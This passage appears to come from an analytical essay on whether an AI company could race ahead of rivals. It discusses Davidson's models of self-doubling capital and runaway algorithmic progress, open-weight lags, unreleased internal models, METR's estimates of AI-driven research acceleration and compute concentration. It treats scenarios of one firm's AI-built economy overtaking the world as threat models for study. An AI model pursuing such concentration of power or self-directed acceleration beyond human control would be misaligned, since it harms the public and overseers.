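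Davidson estimates the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. He generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of it and keeps its lead for another nine months. If its factories and robots can double every month, it ends up with $512 trillion, just enough to overtake the rest of the world. He originally expected such capital to take about a year to double, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years. He has since become less confident in that estimate, because software might already have improved enormously before the company began building.

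Governments would have strong reasons to intervene, since factories that can copy themselves can also make weapons. The East India Company depended on a stronger state throughout its rise, and a company with such factories would too, at least until its robots could defend it.

### Whether the research loop runs away

All of these scenarios need AI research to keep speeding up, and newer work tries to say when it would. In Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, the deciding quantity is

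r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

An algorithm is twice as efficient if it gets the same result from half the computation. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, more efficient algorithms have the same effect as adding researchers. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. This is the earlier condition on Jones's two exponents, written in another form.

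In Davidson's illustration, progress above the threshold rises steeply between five and eight months after AI takes over the research. On that timetable, a three-month lead would matter a great deal, because a rival on the same path would be only two months in when the leader's progress took off at five months.

Past data may overstate r, because many algorithms work better at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. It was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ computing operations and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. Extrapolating that trend gives about 91 times at the scale at which researchers introduced it in 2017. Companies have been finding new algorithms and then training on many more chips, which makes the algorithms look better than they would with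 a fixed number of chips.

Davidson thinks the correction is small because he guesses that companies compare models trained only months apart, between which computing power has not grown much. He asks the companies to publish the figures that would show how large the correction is. Until they do, outsiders cannot say with much confidence which side of the threshold the companies are on.

### How far behind the followers are

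No developer had a large public lead in late 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166. The leader also varies by field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

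Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were a few months behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long they took to match the closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap was wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed models from six or seven months earlier.

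These followers are good enough to compete for customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had taken Anthropic to over $65 billion in annualised revenue. Investors worried that cheap open models would turn AI into a commodity and destroy the leaders' profit margins, roughly as happened to the farmers on Cochrane's treadmill.

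A discovery in cryptography suggests that secrecy has limits even among the leading AI companies. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Like the British codebreakers and American academics in the 1970s, the two groups had similar tools and reached similar results, without needing leaks from each other. The companies added that American laboratories "are not the only research labs".

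The time between the two discoveries is harder to judge because the companies are withholding the exact timelines, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They also won't publish their methods, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. For now, only two companies and some government officials seem to have this valuable and dangerous knowledge. That is much more concentrated than most inventions in this history, though not a monopoly.

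### What the leaders keep back

Public rankings leave out the leading companies' best models. On 4 December Anthropic published scores for three unreleased models on its own version of the Epoch index. According to 机器之心's Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the August model scored 175.8, the September model 181.8 and the November model 186.3. Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, but Anthropic tested it in the public configuration and its own models in the best internal configuration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI also has a stronger unreleased model.

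Anthropic's September model thus already beat the best model its customers could use in early December. Raschka's 93-day gap is measured against released models, so the best open-weight model was probably at least five months behind what Anthropic was using internally. The leading laboratories are a mild version of UberTool, because they sell good tools but keep better ones for their own staff for a few months.

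Those tools do a growing share of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code as of May 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much this speeds Anthropic up from August to October. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. It also found that AI had not yet carried out major, high-impact training work by itself.

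A roughly twofold acceleration is modest for a company whose AI writes most of its code, and it fits the point about the half of the work that AI has not sped up. It could still be an early stage of a larger acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

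Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, explaining that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that its rivals could use what it knows, so its secrecy is evidence both that its ideas would spread if it let them and that it can slow their spread.

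### Algorithms and chips

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become before safeguards are ready. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any single training run.

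This should help followers, because a good algorithm is nonrival and a data centre is not. A forum user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, sees it as bad news for plans to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller clusters that nobody watches may soon be enough. (A reply there notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.)

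Yet AI research still takes a lot of computing power, even if training a finished model takes little. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for this research, because developers need chips for experiments, for generating training data and for the later stages of training. A follower with few chips would also gain less from a leaked algorithm if the algorithm, like the transformer, works best at large scale. And when AI does the research, a company's chips limit how many AI researchers it can run. Algorithms could then improve quickly at a company with a great many chips and slowly everywhere else.

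No company is close to controlling the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably have less than half of the world's AI computing power. Their share could rise a lot within a few years, but any one of them would struggle to outbid the rest because the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion.

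### What would show that someone was pulling ahead

A follower can fall further behind in capability even if its lag in days stays the same. Anthropic's internal scores rose by 10.5 points between August and November, so a rival three months behind was 10.5 points behind. If progress doubled in speed and the rival stayed three months behind, the gap would double to 21 points. Christiano's view would gain support if followers' lags shrank as progress accelerated, and Bostrom's would if the lags stayed the same or grew, especially if only one company accelerated.

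So far the acceleration does not seem confined to one company. 机器之心 reports that METR found one measure of OpenAI's progress, how well its models predict text, had been improving 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, although broader scores did not speed up nearly as much.

The leading companies also do not act as if they expect to take everything, since a company that did would stop selling its best models and tell its rivals nothing. OpenAI published its training trend while acknowledging that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood, and Anthropic followed within two weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced on 30 November that the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and safety. Six weeks is nearly half of the 93 days by which Kimi trailed. Hanson's view would look weaker if a company began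 waiting years instead of months to sell its finished models and kept growing, because the loop would then no longer depend on customers for its best tools.

Output is the most direct test, and by that measure the leading AI companies are still tiny. Annualised revenue of $65 billion is about 0.06% of world output, even counting all of it as value added. A company of that size would have to double about 11 times relative to everyone else to produce half of world output, and long before then it would need to own mines, power stations and factories as well as software.
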